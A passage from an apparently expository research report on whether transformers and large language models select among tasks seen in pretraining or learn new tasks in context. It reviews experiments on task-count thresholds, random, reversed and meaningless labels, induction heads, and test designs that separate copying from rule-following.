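Raventós and colleagues also report a second, much higher threshold, between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). Training on more sequences per task moved the model back towards the seen-tasks predictor when the number of tasks was below this threshold, and towards ridge regression when it was above. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was about 2,900 tasks. Adding layers or widening the model's internal representation raised the threshold, while stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it.

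So the threshold depends partly on the network. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* proves that a model with a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the transformer's main operation, needs only a small number of training tasks to come close to the best ridge regression. Presumably such a model has little room to store a table of tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* uses a measure of task diversity other than the number of tasks and also finds a transition from a specialised solution to a more general one.

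### Longer training can reverse the verdict

Wurgaft and colleagues varied both the number of training tasks and the length of training in three settings: the urns, linear regression, and a classification problem with two labels. In all three, when training length was fixed, adding training tasks made the model resemble the general predictor instead of the seen-tasks predictor. With an intermediate number of tasks, such as 256 urns in the urn setting, the model first handled new tasks well, but with longer training it lost this ability and came to resemble the seen-tasks predictor. This pattern is known as transient generalisation.

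Their explanation is a trade-off between fit and complexity. The seen-tasks predictor fits the training data better, but it needs a table of all the tasks, whereas the general predictor is a short program whatever the number of tasks. They express the balance as log odds in favour of the seen-tasks predictor:

$$\log\frac{P(S)}{P(G)}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)$$

*N* is the number of training steps, Δ*L* is the seen-tasks predictor's advantage in average loss, and Δ*K* is its extra complexity, which they estimate from the compressed size of each predictor's code and data. Early in training the complexity term is larger, which favours the general predictor. The loss term grows with *N* and eventually overtakes it, but this takes longer when there are more tasks to store. They fitted three constants, γ, α and a power applied to the complexities, on 80 per cent of the combinations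 of task number and training length. In regression, the blend of the two predictors accounted for about 97 per cent of the variance in the transformers' predictions. That is a very good fit for three constants, although it covers only prompts from the training tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether a model trained on enough tasks eventually reverts to the seen-tasks predictor. Raventós and colleagues concluded that above their higher threshold, further training only brings the model closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues call this refuted, because their regression models with 256 and 512 tasks kept approaching both predictors, but approached the seen-tasks predictor faster. "Refuted" seems too strong, because those task counts are well below even the threshold of 2,900 that Raventós and colleagues found for their small transformer. The noise and prompt lengths also differed,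 so the two groups may have been on different sides of the threshold.

In their classification setting, the prompt consists of labelled items, and the query is a noisy version of one of them. The "memorizing" predictor ignores these demonstrations and recalls the label the item had in training, while the "generalizing" predictor copies the label of the most similar item in the prompt. In this report's terms, that is closer to a test of answer memorisation against prompt copying, so the result has little bearing on task selection.

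### Four predictors and a look inside

Two reference predictors may not be enough, because a model can differ from both in what information it takes from the prompt. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one, and each of theirs had ten states. They compared the models with four Bayesian predictors:

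| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| **Selects among the training chains** | 1-Mem | 2-Mem |
| **Works for any chain in the family** | 1-Gen | 2-Gen |

Almost every model began close to 1-Gen, which only counts states. An experimenter who had only the two predictors on the right would have had to describe this stage as a mixture of strategies that the model had not yet acquired. The next stage depended on the number of chains. With fewer than about 94, the model moved to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem, and it could not handle new chains. With more than that, it jumped to 2-Gen. It could later drift into 2-Mem, unless there were more than about 7,000 chains. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated from how the delay before this drift grew with the number of chains, since no finite training run can show that a model will never change.

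The lower threshold depended on which circuit formed first. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the circuit behind 2-Gen, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by feeding the model the identity of the chain, the threshold rose tenfold. Near the threshold, the outcome also depended on chance. Of 64 models trained on the same 94 chains from different random starting weights, some acquired the general circuit early and others didn't acquire it at all within 50,000 steps. A verdict based on one training run could therefore depend on the starting weights.

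Gibson and colleagues also tested selection by intervening in the network. In models that had reached 2-Mem, the second attention layer averaged information from the whole prompt into one vector. They took this vector from a prompt generated by chain B and inserted it while the model was reading a prompt from chain A. The model then predicted the next state using B's transition probabilities. This is about as direct as evidence for selection gets, because changing the vector alone changed which stored task the model carried out.

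### Selecting a family of tasks

In all these experiments, a task is a single urn, vector or chain. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) asked instead whether a transformer can select the right family of functions. In one experiment, half of the training prompts used linear functions with 20 random coefficients, and the other half used linear functions in which only two of the 20 were nonzero. The resulting model did about as well on each family as a model trained on that family alone, so having to infer the family from the prompt barely reduced its performance.

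When a test function had about four non-zero coefficients, which fits neither family well, the model's predictions fell between those of the two specialised models. That looks more like averaging than choosing one family.

The model did much worse on functions outside its training families. When trained on straight lines and sine waves, it could continue either, but its predictions became erratic when the demonstrations came from a weighted sum of the two, unless one of them dominated. It also failed on sine waves with extreme frequencies. These were possible in training but had a combined probability of less than one in ten million, so a task can have a positive prior and still be too rare for the model to learn.

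Whether these results support task selection depends on whether a task is a single function or a family of functions. Yadlowsky and colleagues drew a fresh function for every training prompt, so the test functions were new even when their family had appeared in training. If each function is a task, the model handled new tasks very well and the selection hypothesis is false. If each family is a task, the model selected almost perfectly among the families it was trained on and failed on others.

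### The outcome that refutes selection

Each urn, vector or chain counts as one task here. A result refutes the claim that the model selects among seen tasks if the model's errors on prompts from tasks drawn after training are smaller than the seen-tasks predictor's by a preset margin, in several training runs. This comparison already allows for averaging over partly correct tasks. A relative distance below 0.5 is not enough, because a half-trained model that is bad at everything could also score below 0.5.

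A defender of the claim might object that the model's prior over the training tasks differs from the one in the formula. This wouldn't help with the two urns, because no prior over them gives green a probability above 0.30. With thousands of urns, some prior could match almost any new urn, so the defender has to name the prior before the test. The obvious choice is the frequency of each task in the training data, which the experimenters know.

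By this standard, Raventós and colleagues refuted the claim that models trained on well over 64 regression tasks select among the tasks they had seen. Gibson and colleagues refuted it for models trained on more than about 94 chains, at least during part of their training. Models with the same architectures but fewer training tasks behaved consistently with the hypothesis. So even among these small models, whether a transformer selects among seen tasks depends on the particular model and how much it has been trained.

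The regression results are the clearest refutation because the query is a new point whose answer appears nowhere in the prompt. The general predictors for urns and chains only tally what is already in the prompt, which is close to copying it. But the regression results don't rule out compositional task selection. Any list of eight numbers is a weighted sum of eight suitably varied training vectors, so a defender could describe every new regression task as a combination of old ones. The erratic predictions for sums of lines and sine waves are evidence against a general ability to add tasks together, though they come from a different model and different functions.

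### Why the verdicts don't carry over to large language models

Even if a large language model has trained on far more than 64 tasks, or even 33,000, these thresholds don't show that it can learn new ones. They changed with the size of the network, the weight decay, the number of dimensions and the speed at which circuits formed. Large language models have more training tasks than these transformers, which favours the general predictor, but they also have far more capacity to store tasks, which favours the seen-tasks predictor. Nobody knows how to work out the net effect for web text.

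The training data also differ from a language model's. Every sequence in these experiments consists only of examples from one task, and the tasks are usually equally common. Raventós and colleagues point out that the text used to train language models contains very few examples in the format of an in-context prompt. Some tasks in that text are presumably millions of times more common than others, so a single model might select among the common tasks and do something else with the rare ones.

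Even the step from numbers to tokens, the units of text that language models read, is uncertain. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried a language-model version of their one-dimensional experiments, sorting the numbers into bins and treating each bin as a token, but they couldn't get the loss to fall much.

The general predictor is the biggest obstacle to running this test on pretrained language models. For urns, the predictor follows from the rule that every mix of colours is equally likely. No such rule defines the family of tasks that includes sentiment labelling, so nobody can calculate how an ideal learner of new language tasks would answer. Experiments on pretrained models therefore rely on changes to the prompt, such as new labels, for which a model that selects a known task should answer differently from one that learns a new task.

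## Changing the labels and giving the model new tasks

An experimenter can make a familiar task less familiar in steps by assigning its labels at random, reversing them, replacing them with meaningless words and finally rewriting the inputs as well. Each step removes more of what a model could use to recognise a training task. If the model only selects among those tasks, it should stop following the demonstrations at some step. Most of the published tests used models released between 2019 and 2024, so their percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the same problems of interpretation arise with newer models.

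### Labels assigned at random

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that random labels did little harm. They tested six language models, the largest being GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, with labels that were either correct or drawn at random from the task's label set. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

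Task selection predicts this small loss from random labels if the pairing of inputs with labels is only weak evidence of which task applies. Otherwise it can predict a much bigger loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has learned ordinary sentiment labelling and a reversed version that is a thousand times rarer, and that it assigns a 95 per cent probability to each label following whichever rule applies. Each correct label then multiplies the odds for the ordinary rule by 19, and each wrong label divides them by 19. In 23 per cent of prompts with 16 random labels, at least ten labels will be wrong, which makes the reversed rule more probable. If the model follows the more probable rule and normally labels reviews with 90 per cent accuracy, its accuracy would average about 72 per cent across all these prompts.

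Min and colleagues saw nothing like that, even when they made every label wrong. In three of four combinations of model and task type, prompts with only wrong labels kept at least 92 per cent of the improvement that demonstrations bring. The fourth combination, GPT-J on classification, lost nearly 10 points. To explain these results, a defender of the selection claim has to say that reversed labelling was not among the tasks these models knew, or that the models made little use of the pairing of inputs with labels.

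Other changes to the demonstrations reduced performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with random sentences from another corpus, three of four set-ups lost between 3 and 16 points. When they replaced the label words with random English words, the loss was 5 to 16 points with the direct method, which picks the label that is most probable after the input, but at most 2 with the channel method, which picks the label that makes the input most probable. Demonstrations with only inputs or only labels gave results about as bad as no demonstrations, or worse. These results fit a model that recognises the task from its topic, label words and format.

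Min and colleagues concluded that, on a strict definition of learning, language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt. Their results support a weaker claim, that the models could do without correct labels on tasks they had already learned. In the main experiment, the correct labels added nothing to what the models had already learned about sentiment or paraphrase. The test with random English words as labels doesn't show that the models were unable to learn a new rule, because the words had no consistent relation to the inputs and there was no rule to learn.

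Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) agree in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it, but they prove this only for tasks in the pretraining mixture.

### An average that hid the differences

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) re-examined the random-label result dataset by dataset. It fitted a line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels and used the slope to measure sensitivity to labels. Across 17 classification datasets, the slope was about 0.31. Random labels in a two-label task leave about half the demonstrations correct, so this slope implies that they lower accuracy by about 15 points. On individual datasets, the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. For GPT-J on a hate-speech dataset, accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between entirely correct and entirely wrong labels.

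The disagreement came partly from differences in method and datasets. The channel method is less sensitive to wrong labels than the direct method, and calibrating a model's label probabilities also reduces its sensitivity. On datasets where the slope was below 0.1, the models could hardly do the task even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower accuracy much. Such a study should therefore first show that the model beats chance with correct labels, then report each dataset separately.

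A second measure in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* is the share of the benefit of demonstrations that depends on correct labels:

$$\text{label effect ratio}=\frac{\text{score with correct labels}-\text{score with random labels}}{\text{score with correct labels}-\text{score without demonstrations}}$$

If the scores are 80 per cent with correct labels, 70 per cent with random labels and 50 per cent with no demonstrations, the ratio is (80 − 70)/(80 − 50), or a third. The ratio becomes unstable when demonstrations barely help, because the denominator is then close to zero. The published version limits the ratio to between 0 and 1, which can hide this instability.

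Min and colleagues later acknowledged that datasets differ, and they reported a gap of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a dataset of financial news. Their original finding now stands only as an average over particular datasets and methods. Neither side's results refute task selection. A large loss contradicts only those defenders who said beforehand that the pairing of inputs with labels was irrelevant. A small loss would also be expected from a model that can learn new rules but doesn't need to.

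### Reversed labels

Reversing every label makes the demonstrations contradict what the model learned in training. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Wei, Wei and colleagues reversed a growing share of the labels in two-label tasks, with 16 demonstrations per class. They scored the answers against the original labels, so accuracy well below 50 per cent means the model followed the reversed labels.

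The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with no labels reversed to 22.5 per cent with all of them reversed, so it gave the reversed answer 77.5 per cent of the time when all the labels were reversed. Small models hardly changed their answers. The GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion weights, fell to about chance but not clearly below it.

Reversing the sentiment labels gives a dramatic result, but it is a weak test of the claim. If reversed sentiment labelling is not a training task, selection among training tasks cannot produce the 22.5 per cent result. But two labels allow only two pairings, so a defender has to add just one task to accommodate the result, and web text plausibly contains sarcasm and games of saying the opposite. The model could select this task even if its prior probability were one in a million. If each reversed demonstration multiplies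 the odds by 19, five multiply them by about 2.5 million, and these prompts had 32. Copying the label of a similar demonstration would also produce reversed answers.

The effect of model size also doesn't show whether a model learns a reversed task from the prompt or selects one it already knows. A small model may fail to follow reversed labels because it can't learn the reversal, or because it never acquired a rare reversed task that a larger model can select. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2023) offers another explanation. In its simplified models, larger networks are more sensitive to noise in the prompt than smaller ones, so larger models might follow reversed labels partly because of this sensitivity.

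Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, complicates the test for newer models. Wei and colleagues found that it improved performance with meaningless labels but made models less likely to follow reversed ones. So an instruction-tuned model that still answers "Positive" for a favourable review, despite reversed labels in its context, may have inferred the reversed rule but applied the ordinary one.

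### Meaningless labels

Meaningless labels remove that conflict. Wei and colleagues consistently replaced "negative" with "foo" and "positive" with "bar", and made similar replacements in their other tasks. If the model is selecting among its training tasks, its accuracy should be about 50 per cent with two balanced labels, provided that no training task uses the new words in this way.

Large models were only slightly less accurate than with ordinary labels, while small models lost much more accuracy. On some tasks, only a very large model beat chance. In textual entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another), Google's PaLM was near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion weights and well above it with 540 billion. On easier tasks such as film-review sentiment, even small models beat chance.

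Li and colleagues used the same idea to test three hypotheses. The first is selection among training tasks. The second is meta-learning, in which pretraining teaches the model a general learning procedure that it runs on the demonstrations. The third is compositional task selection, which they call structured task selection. They kept the reviews and replaced the two sentiment labels with "por" and "Ne", fragments of the dummy text that designers use to fill pages. For four news topics, they used "Mag", "Am", "Num" and "Lab". They call the tasks with replaced labels response-altered tasks.

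Answers were scored by F1, which penalises both missed and false uses of each label. With few demonstrations, LLaMA2-70B (Meta's model with 70 billion weights) scored near chance. With more, its score rose above 80 per cent, and on two of the three datasets it matched its performance with the ordinary labels. The version with 7 billion weights also scored well above chance after 32 demonstrations. If the relabelled tasks were new to the models, these results contradict the claim that the models select a task learned in training.

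Li and colleagues say their set-up is similar to the one in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) by Pan, Gao and colleagues, which separates recognising a task from learning it. Meaningless labels help separate the two because recognising that the prompt is about sentiment doesn't reveal which label goes with favourable reviews.

### Was the relabelled task really new?

Li and colleagues write that a relabelled task was "almost certainly not observed" in pretraining, but they report no search of the training text, which Meta has not published. Their guess is plausible for the labels "por" and "Ne", but it would be a poor one for labels such as "A" and "B", which Wei and colleagues also list as unrelated to the task. People use these letters as codes for many kinds of categories.

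Choosing new labels at random gives a better argument that the renaming is new to the model than guessing what the training text contains. LLaMA2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about a billion ways to rename two labels. Even if the training text demonstrated a million renamings of sentiment labels, a random pair would match one of them only about once in a thousand draws. So if a model succeeds on many random pairs, there is no need to search the corpus for them. Li and colleagues drew 500 random renamings for a later experiment, and there is better reason to think these were new to the model than the hand-picked fragments were.

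However, the model has little new to learn in this task. The prompt shows both new words, so the model only has to infer which one goes with favourable reviews, which is one bit of information. Four labels can be matched to four classes in 24 ways, or 4.6 bits. For the 14 classes of DBpedia, a dataset of short encyclopedia descriptions, there are about 87 billion ways, or 36 bits. Success with "por" and "Ne" refutes the claim that demonstrations can only identify a training task, but the model may have learned very little from them.

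A defender of the claim might reply that large models have already practised applying arbitrary dictionaries in training, because web text is full of glossaries, codebooks and map legends. If the prompt stated that "por" means positive, looking it up would be a fixed operation on the text, and few people would call it learning. But the relabelled reviews don't state what the labels mean. The model has to work that out from the demonstrations, because training didn't supply the dictionary's contents.

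A defender of the claim also can't count "infer a dictionary from the examples, then apply it" as the training task, because a task has to be a fixed rule that the demonstrations can identify but not change.

### The rescue by composition

Li and colleagues propose that the model labels the sentiment as usual and then renames the label. They could test the second step without any reviews. In this lookup test, the prompt lists 32 pairs, each consisting of an original label and its new word, and the query is a label that has already appeared in the list. The mappings were either random or natural: an antonym, a synonym, or a keyword from the same field. LLaMA2-70B obtained these average F1 scores:

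| New word for each label | Two sentiment labels | Four news topics | Fourteen DBpedia classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | 93.2% | 93.8% | 59.8% |
| Antonym | 97.0% | 99.9% | 84.5% |
| Synonym | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Keyword | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.3% |

The 59.8 per cent figure counts against the claim if dictionary lookup is counted as a training task, because the model often missed the right answer even though it was in the prompt. Synonyms and keywords did better, however, as one would expect if familiar mappings are easier to select.

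That advantage may also arise because the synonyms and keywords are ordinary words, while a random token may be a rare fragment that the model seldom produces in any context. An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the ordinary words and shuffling them among the classes, so that "firm" stands for plants and "flower" for companies. Scores should drop towards those for random tokens if familiarity of the mapping matters, and stay high if only the words matter.

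Li and colleagues compared the lookup scores of their 500 random mappings with the scores on reviews relabelled by the same mappings. The correlations were between 0.34 and 0.42, so lookup scores accounted for roughly 12 to 18 per cent of the variation in review scores. Composition would produce a positive correlation, but so would errors caused by awkward output tokens, since both tests used the same tokens. A better-controlled comparison would use pairs of mappings that contain the same words in swapped roles.

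Li and colleagues' last piece of evidence is a set of synonym chains, like the one from "positive" to "tang". LLaMA2-70B learned these mappings with an F1 above 90 per cent. Li and colleagues use them to illustrate how a combination of familiar steps can look arbitrary, and they admit that they can't build every arbitrary mapping this way. But the model averaged 93.2 per cent on random two-word mappings, so a score above 90 doesn't show that it used the chain. Scores fell as the chains grew longer, as we'd expect if the model were combining the steps. But longer chains also end in words less related to the original label, which could cause the same decline.

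The evidence for composition is suggestive. Composition would explain why LLaMA2 could handle new labels but did better on some mappings than others. However, each supporting result has a simpler explanation that the experiments didn't rule out.

### Rewritten inputs

In their most severe change, Li and colleagues kept the labels and transformed the input text, including the words "Review" and "Sentiment" in the template. They call the results prompt-altered tasks. The transformation is a fixed function, so it preserves the relation between inputs and labels. For example, it could replace each word with an arbitrary other word, using the same replacement every time.

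If the model only selects among tasks it learned in training, it should score at chance here. A score reliably above chance would contradict that claim. According to Li and colleagues, a model that meta-learns should do about as well as it did with new labels, because the two tasks are formally almost the same. The model's score stayed near or below chance, even with prompts of the maximum length. Random guessing gives an average F1 of 41 per cent over the three datasets. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier that saw only which tokens each input contained, reached about 50 per cent from the same demonstrations.

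Li and colleagues conclude that the model does not learn by running a general procedure on the demonstrations. This goes too far, because the two tasks are equivalent only to a learner that knows no English. Someone who reads English can work out from a few reviews that "por" marks the good ones. If the reviews were in an unfamiliar cipher, the same person would have to learn each word's meaning separately, and most words in a new review would not have appeared often enough in the demonstrations for that. The failure on rewritten inputs shows that LLaMA2 needed text it could read, not that it cannot learn a new rule about readable text.

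The comparison with logistic regression does little to change this. The classifier scored about 50 per cent, only nine points above guessing, so the demonstrations evidently contained little that a simple learner could use. A fairer test would use a transformation and a number of demonstrations for which the classifier does well. Another useful control would be to add a dictionary for decoding the altered words to the prompt. If the model then succeeded, it probably failed earlier because it couldn't read the text.

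A second experiment by Li and colleagues tested the more specific claim that in-context learning imitates linear regression trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps. They ran such a regression on the lookup task, using LLaMA2's numerical representations of the tokens. It scored 100 per cent for the sentiment labels and news topics and 99.9 per cent for DBpedia, where LLaMA2 itself scored 59.8 per cent. So the model was not carrying out that regression accurately. They also report no correlation between the two sets of DBpedia scores, but this adds little because the regression's scores were almost all perfect and so hardly varied.

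However, Wei and colleagues found that sufficiently large models could do linear classification with meaningless labels. The inputs are lists of numbers, so there is no text to misread, and the rule is a set of coefficients that the model has to estimate. This result is hard to describe as selecting a training task, unless copying from nearby demonstrations explains it.

Kossen, Rainforth and Gal (2023) take a middle position in *In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Learns Label Relationships*. They conclude that in-context learning does pick up relationships between inputs and labels but is not conventional learning. Li and colleagues cite them for the second point, though the first is just as relevant to selection. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu et al. (2025) similarly conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training corpus but is not an independent symbolic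 algorithm.

### Rules about strings of symbols

Tasks built from symbols give a model little ordinary text to recognise. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine such tasks, with up to 100 demonstrations and 1.89 million predictions per model. The tasks included deciding whether a binary string contains an even number of zeros, whether a string contains "abcabb", whether a string's second half reverses its first, and whether a series of moves solves a maze. De Wynter mislabelled 5 per cent of the items as a safeguard against memorisation, so a model that had learned the rule should score at most about 95 per cent.

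Accuracy rose with more demonstrations and usually peaked at 50 to 100, far more than a typical prompt contains. With that many, replacing the task description with random words made little difference, and the models' results became more alike. But accuracy could still differ widely between related tasks. The best average across the four models was 94 per cent for finding "abcabb", 61 per cent for reversal and 16 per cent for adding up a vending machine's balance.

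The prompts that achieved 94 per cent included a formal description of the rule, so that score does not prove that the models learned an arbitrary rule from demonstrations. Prompts with demonstrations and no instructions are more informative. They gave the best average on one of the maze tasks, where accuracy rose from 9 per cent with two demonstrations to 77 per cent with 100. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives about 50 per cent, but de Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors, and without instructions the models often got the format wrong. At most, the rise from about 50 to 77 per cent reflects what they learned about mazes. Such studies should therefore report format errors separately from wrong answers, as de Wynter did in a further analysis.

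When GPT-4o received only demonstrations with the negative label, its average accuracy matched or exceeded its accuracy with the ordinary set, though results varied more. This seems hard to reconcile with learning from labels, because such demonstrations contain no contrast between the two answers. The average includes prompts that describe the task, so the model may have relied on the description or on what it already knew.

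De Wynter also made the test items less like the demonstrations, for example by changing the size of the mazes. Accuracy fell as the items became less similar, most steeply for chain-of-thought prompts, in which the model writes out intermediate steps. This counts somewhat against selection, because a model that had identified "even number of zeros" as the task should keep applying that rule when the strings look different. We would expect accuracy to fall if the model had instead picked up superficial regularities from the demonstrations. But some altered items may simply be harder, so the experimenter would have to check that the model can solve them when the prompt states the rule.

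De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, but not a robust one. This conclusion relies on a demanding definition, which requires a low error rate whatever distribution the test items come from. A model can fail that standard and still have acquired a rule from its demonstrations. De Wynter also trained conventional classifiers for some of the tasks, and they beat the language models' average on about half of those. This comparison is uneven, because the classifiers had 2,000 training examples and the language models had at most 100.

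These experiments are stronger evidence about robustness than about task selection. Parity, string reversal and Hamiltonian paths (routes that visit every point of a network once) are textbook problems, so a defender of the claim can say that the models selected a known task and adapted it to new symbols. De Wynter also left out reasoning models, which generate a long chain of thought before answering, because users can't control that chain. De Wynter conjectures that these models would do better but still struggle with complex tasks and unfamiliar test items. That conjecture needs testing because most of today's strongest systems are reasoning models.

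### What would refute compositional selection as well

Compositional selection makes a numerical prediction that Li and colleagues could have checked more directly. If the model first labels a review and then renames the label, its accuracy depends on both steps. Suppose it labels sentiment correctly 95 per cent of the time and finds the right new word 60 per cent of the time. With two labels, two mistakes cancel out, so if the errors are independent the combined accuracy is

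$$0.95\times0.60+0.05\times0.40=0.59$$

A model that scored 90 per cent on the relabelled reviews could not be chaining those two steps in that way. The experimenter would have to measure the steps in prompts similar in length and format to the reviews, because a model may do worse on a bare list of words.

That result would refute one particular combination. To refute all the permitted ones, the experimenters need a rule that is regular enough to learn but too arbitrary to be on the list. They can get one by choosing at random from a family of regular rules. For example, they could write down 40 things that a restaurant review might mention, such as soup, the waiter or the bill, and toss a coin to make each worth plus or minus one point. Reviews with a total above zero get the label "lamp" and all others get "river". Giving each review a random label wouldn't work, because the model would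 learn nothing it could apply to a new review.

There are 2⁴⁰ such rules, or about 1.1 trillion. Under the earlier limit of 1,000 pieces and chains of at most two, the permitted combinations can exactly match at most about one in a million of them. Some combinations will agree with a rule on many reviews by luck, so the model has to score higher than the best permitted combination, not just above 50 per cent. The experimenters can find that combination by running every one on the test reviews.

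Adding demonstrations to the prompt provides a further check. Each two-way label carries at most one bit, so no learner can be sure of identifying one of these rules from fewer than 40 demonstrations, and several hundred would be more realistic. A model that learns the rule should eventually score higher than the best combination, while one that only selects a combination should level off at or below that score, however many demonstrations it gets. The queries also have to be conflict items, to rule out copying.

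Two controls would avoid the ambiguity of the rewritten reviews. The experimenters should ask the model whether each review mentions soup, the waiter and so on, to confirm that it can detect the relevant features. They should also fit a logistic regression to the same 40 features in the same demonstrations, to confirm that the rule can be learned from that data. If both controls succeed and the model still doesn't beat the best permitted combination, that is much stronger evidence against learning than LLaMA2's failure on unreadable text.

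If the model beats it on several rules drawn at random, compositional selection with that list of pieces is false for that model. A defender who then added the piece "give each feature the weight that the demonstrations suggest" would be conceding that the model learns, because that piece is a learning procedure.

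## Telling task selection from copying the prompt

A model can still copy from the prompt when the labels are new words. If a demonstration that resembles the query ends in "lamp", the model can answer "lamp" without working out what the word stands for. To rule this out, experimenters need to know how models copy and which items would get different answers from copying and from selecting a task.

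### How a transformer copies

A transformer moves information between positions in the text through components called attention heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A now appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B.

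An induction head copies from the prompt with the help of an attention head in an earlier layer. The earlier head adds to each token's representation a record of the token before it. The induction head then attends to a position whose recorded token matches the current one, and raises the probability of the token at that position. This mechanism works on random strings, so it doesn't depend on word pairs learned in training.

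Copying can also make predictions worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that when induction heads formed during training, the model got worse at predicting "Potter" there, because it now predicted "Dursley" instead.

Some heads that copy random strings also match by similarity. Olsson and colleagues tested one on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. The head directed about 65 per cent of its attention from the colons to earlier lines of the correct category, and it often skipped lines that shared a word but belonged to another category. Other heads match longer sequences. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports "n-gram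 heads", which look for earlier occurrences of the last few tokens so that the model can tally what came next. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that match similar contexts. Disabling them made induction heads worse at learning from the prompt.

### Why an ordinary prompt can't tell them apart

Here are the two restaurant demonstrations again, with a different query:

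> The soup was cold and the service was slow. → Negative
>
> A wonderful evening from start to finish. → Positive
>
> The soup was cold and the bread was stale. →

At the last arrow, an induction head that matches only the current token finds two earlier arrows, one followed by "Negative" and the other by "Positive", and raises the probability of both words. That would explain why the model answers with one of the two labels, but not which one it chooses. A head that also compares the text before the arrows would favour the first demonstration, which begins almost like the query, and copy "Negative". A model that has selected sentiment labelling also answers "Negative", so a benchmark full of such queries could give nearly the same score to a model that copies from the prompt and one that selects the task.

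The random-label results in the previous section partly depended on Min and colleagues drawing their demonstrations at random, so that few closely resembled the query. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, instead gave GPT-J the training examples most similar to each query, and random labels then hurt performance much more. They use the term "copying effect" for the model's strong tendency to answer with the label of any demonstration very similar to the query.

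To measure the effect, Lyu and colleagues put the query itself among the demonstrations, with either the right or the wrong label. On a dataset of product reviews, the models repeated that label this often:

| Label on the identical demonstration | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Incorrect | 73.9% | 81.7% |

Only the second row helps much in telling task selection from copying. With ordinary demonstrations, GPT-J labelled about 84 per cent of these reviews correctly, so without copying it would have agreed with a wrong label about 16 per cent of the time. The rise from 16 to 74 per cent is hard to explain if the model simply selected sentiment labelling. But a prompt rarely contains its own query, and a careful reader who trusted the prompt might also repeat the label given there. A fairer test would use a query that is similar to a demonstration but not identical.

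### Building a conflict item

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) used items with two features. Suppose a prompt labels a red circle and a red square "dax" and a blue square "wif", and the model must then label a blue circle. Colour predicts the label perfectly, so a model that follows the simplest rule answers "wif". A model that goes by similarity could give either label, because the blue circle shares one feature with the red circle ("dax") and one with the blue square ("wif").

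A model might also favour colour for reasons unrelated to the rule. Chan and colleagues therefore ran a control in which neither feature was the better predictor, and found that their language model did favour colour. Relative to that baseline, a model with 70 billion parameters followed the rule part of the time, while one with 1 billion relied almost entirely on similarity.

The weakness of this design is that copying predicts an even split between two labels, which is also what guessing between them would produce. A better item gives copying a definite wrong answer. For the restaurant reviews, the procedure would be:

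1. Pair the query with a demonstration that has similar wording but a different correct answer, as in the first restaurant prompt. Keep every label in the prompt true, because a false label is also evidence about which rule applies.
2. Record the probabilities of both candidate answers as well as the model's first choice. A model can feel a strong pull from the similar demonstration and still answer correctly.
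3. Draw the names, label words and order of the demonstrations at random for each prompt, so that a liking for one word or position can't pass for copying.
4. Delete the similar demonstration and score the candidates again. Then restore it and delete an unrelated demonstration of the same length. If the model was copying, only the first deletion should remove the pull towards the wrong answer.

### The wug test

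Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, applied this kind of design to 17 language models. Each prompt invents endings for four ordinary words and attaches them to made-up nouns. In their example, "small" adds *-il*, "big" adds *-or*, "one" adds *-um* and "many" adds *-nak*. The prompt defines each ending on a separate line, such as "big trum = trum-or", and shows three of the four possible combinations:

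| | one (*-um*) | many (*-nak*) |
|---|---|---|
| **small (*-il*)** | gib-il-um | vok-il-nak |
| **big (*-or*)** | zud-or-um | ? |

The query is "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the ending of the "big" example gives *wug-or-um*. The two candidates differ only in what follows *-or*. At that point, an induction head would match the *-or* in *zud-or-um* and raise the probability of *-um*. Yang and colleagues draw new nouns, new endings and a new missing combination for every prompt, and they shuffle the lines.

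They measure the model's preference by copying's share of the two candidates' combined probability:

$$P(\text{copy})=\frac{p_{\text{copied}}}{p_{\text{copied}}+p_{\text{rule}}}$$
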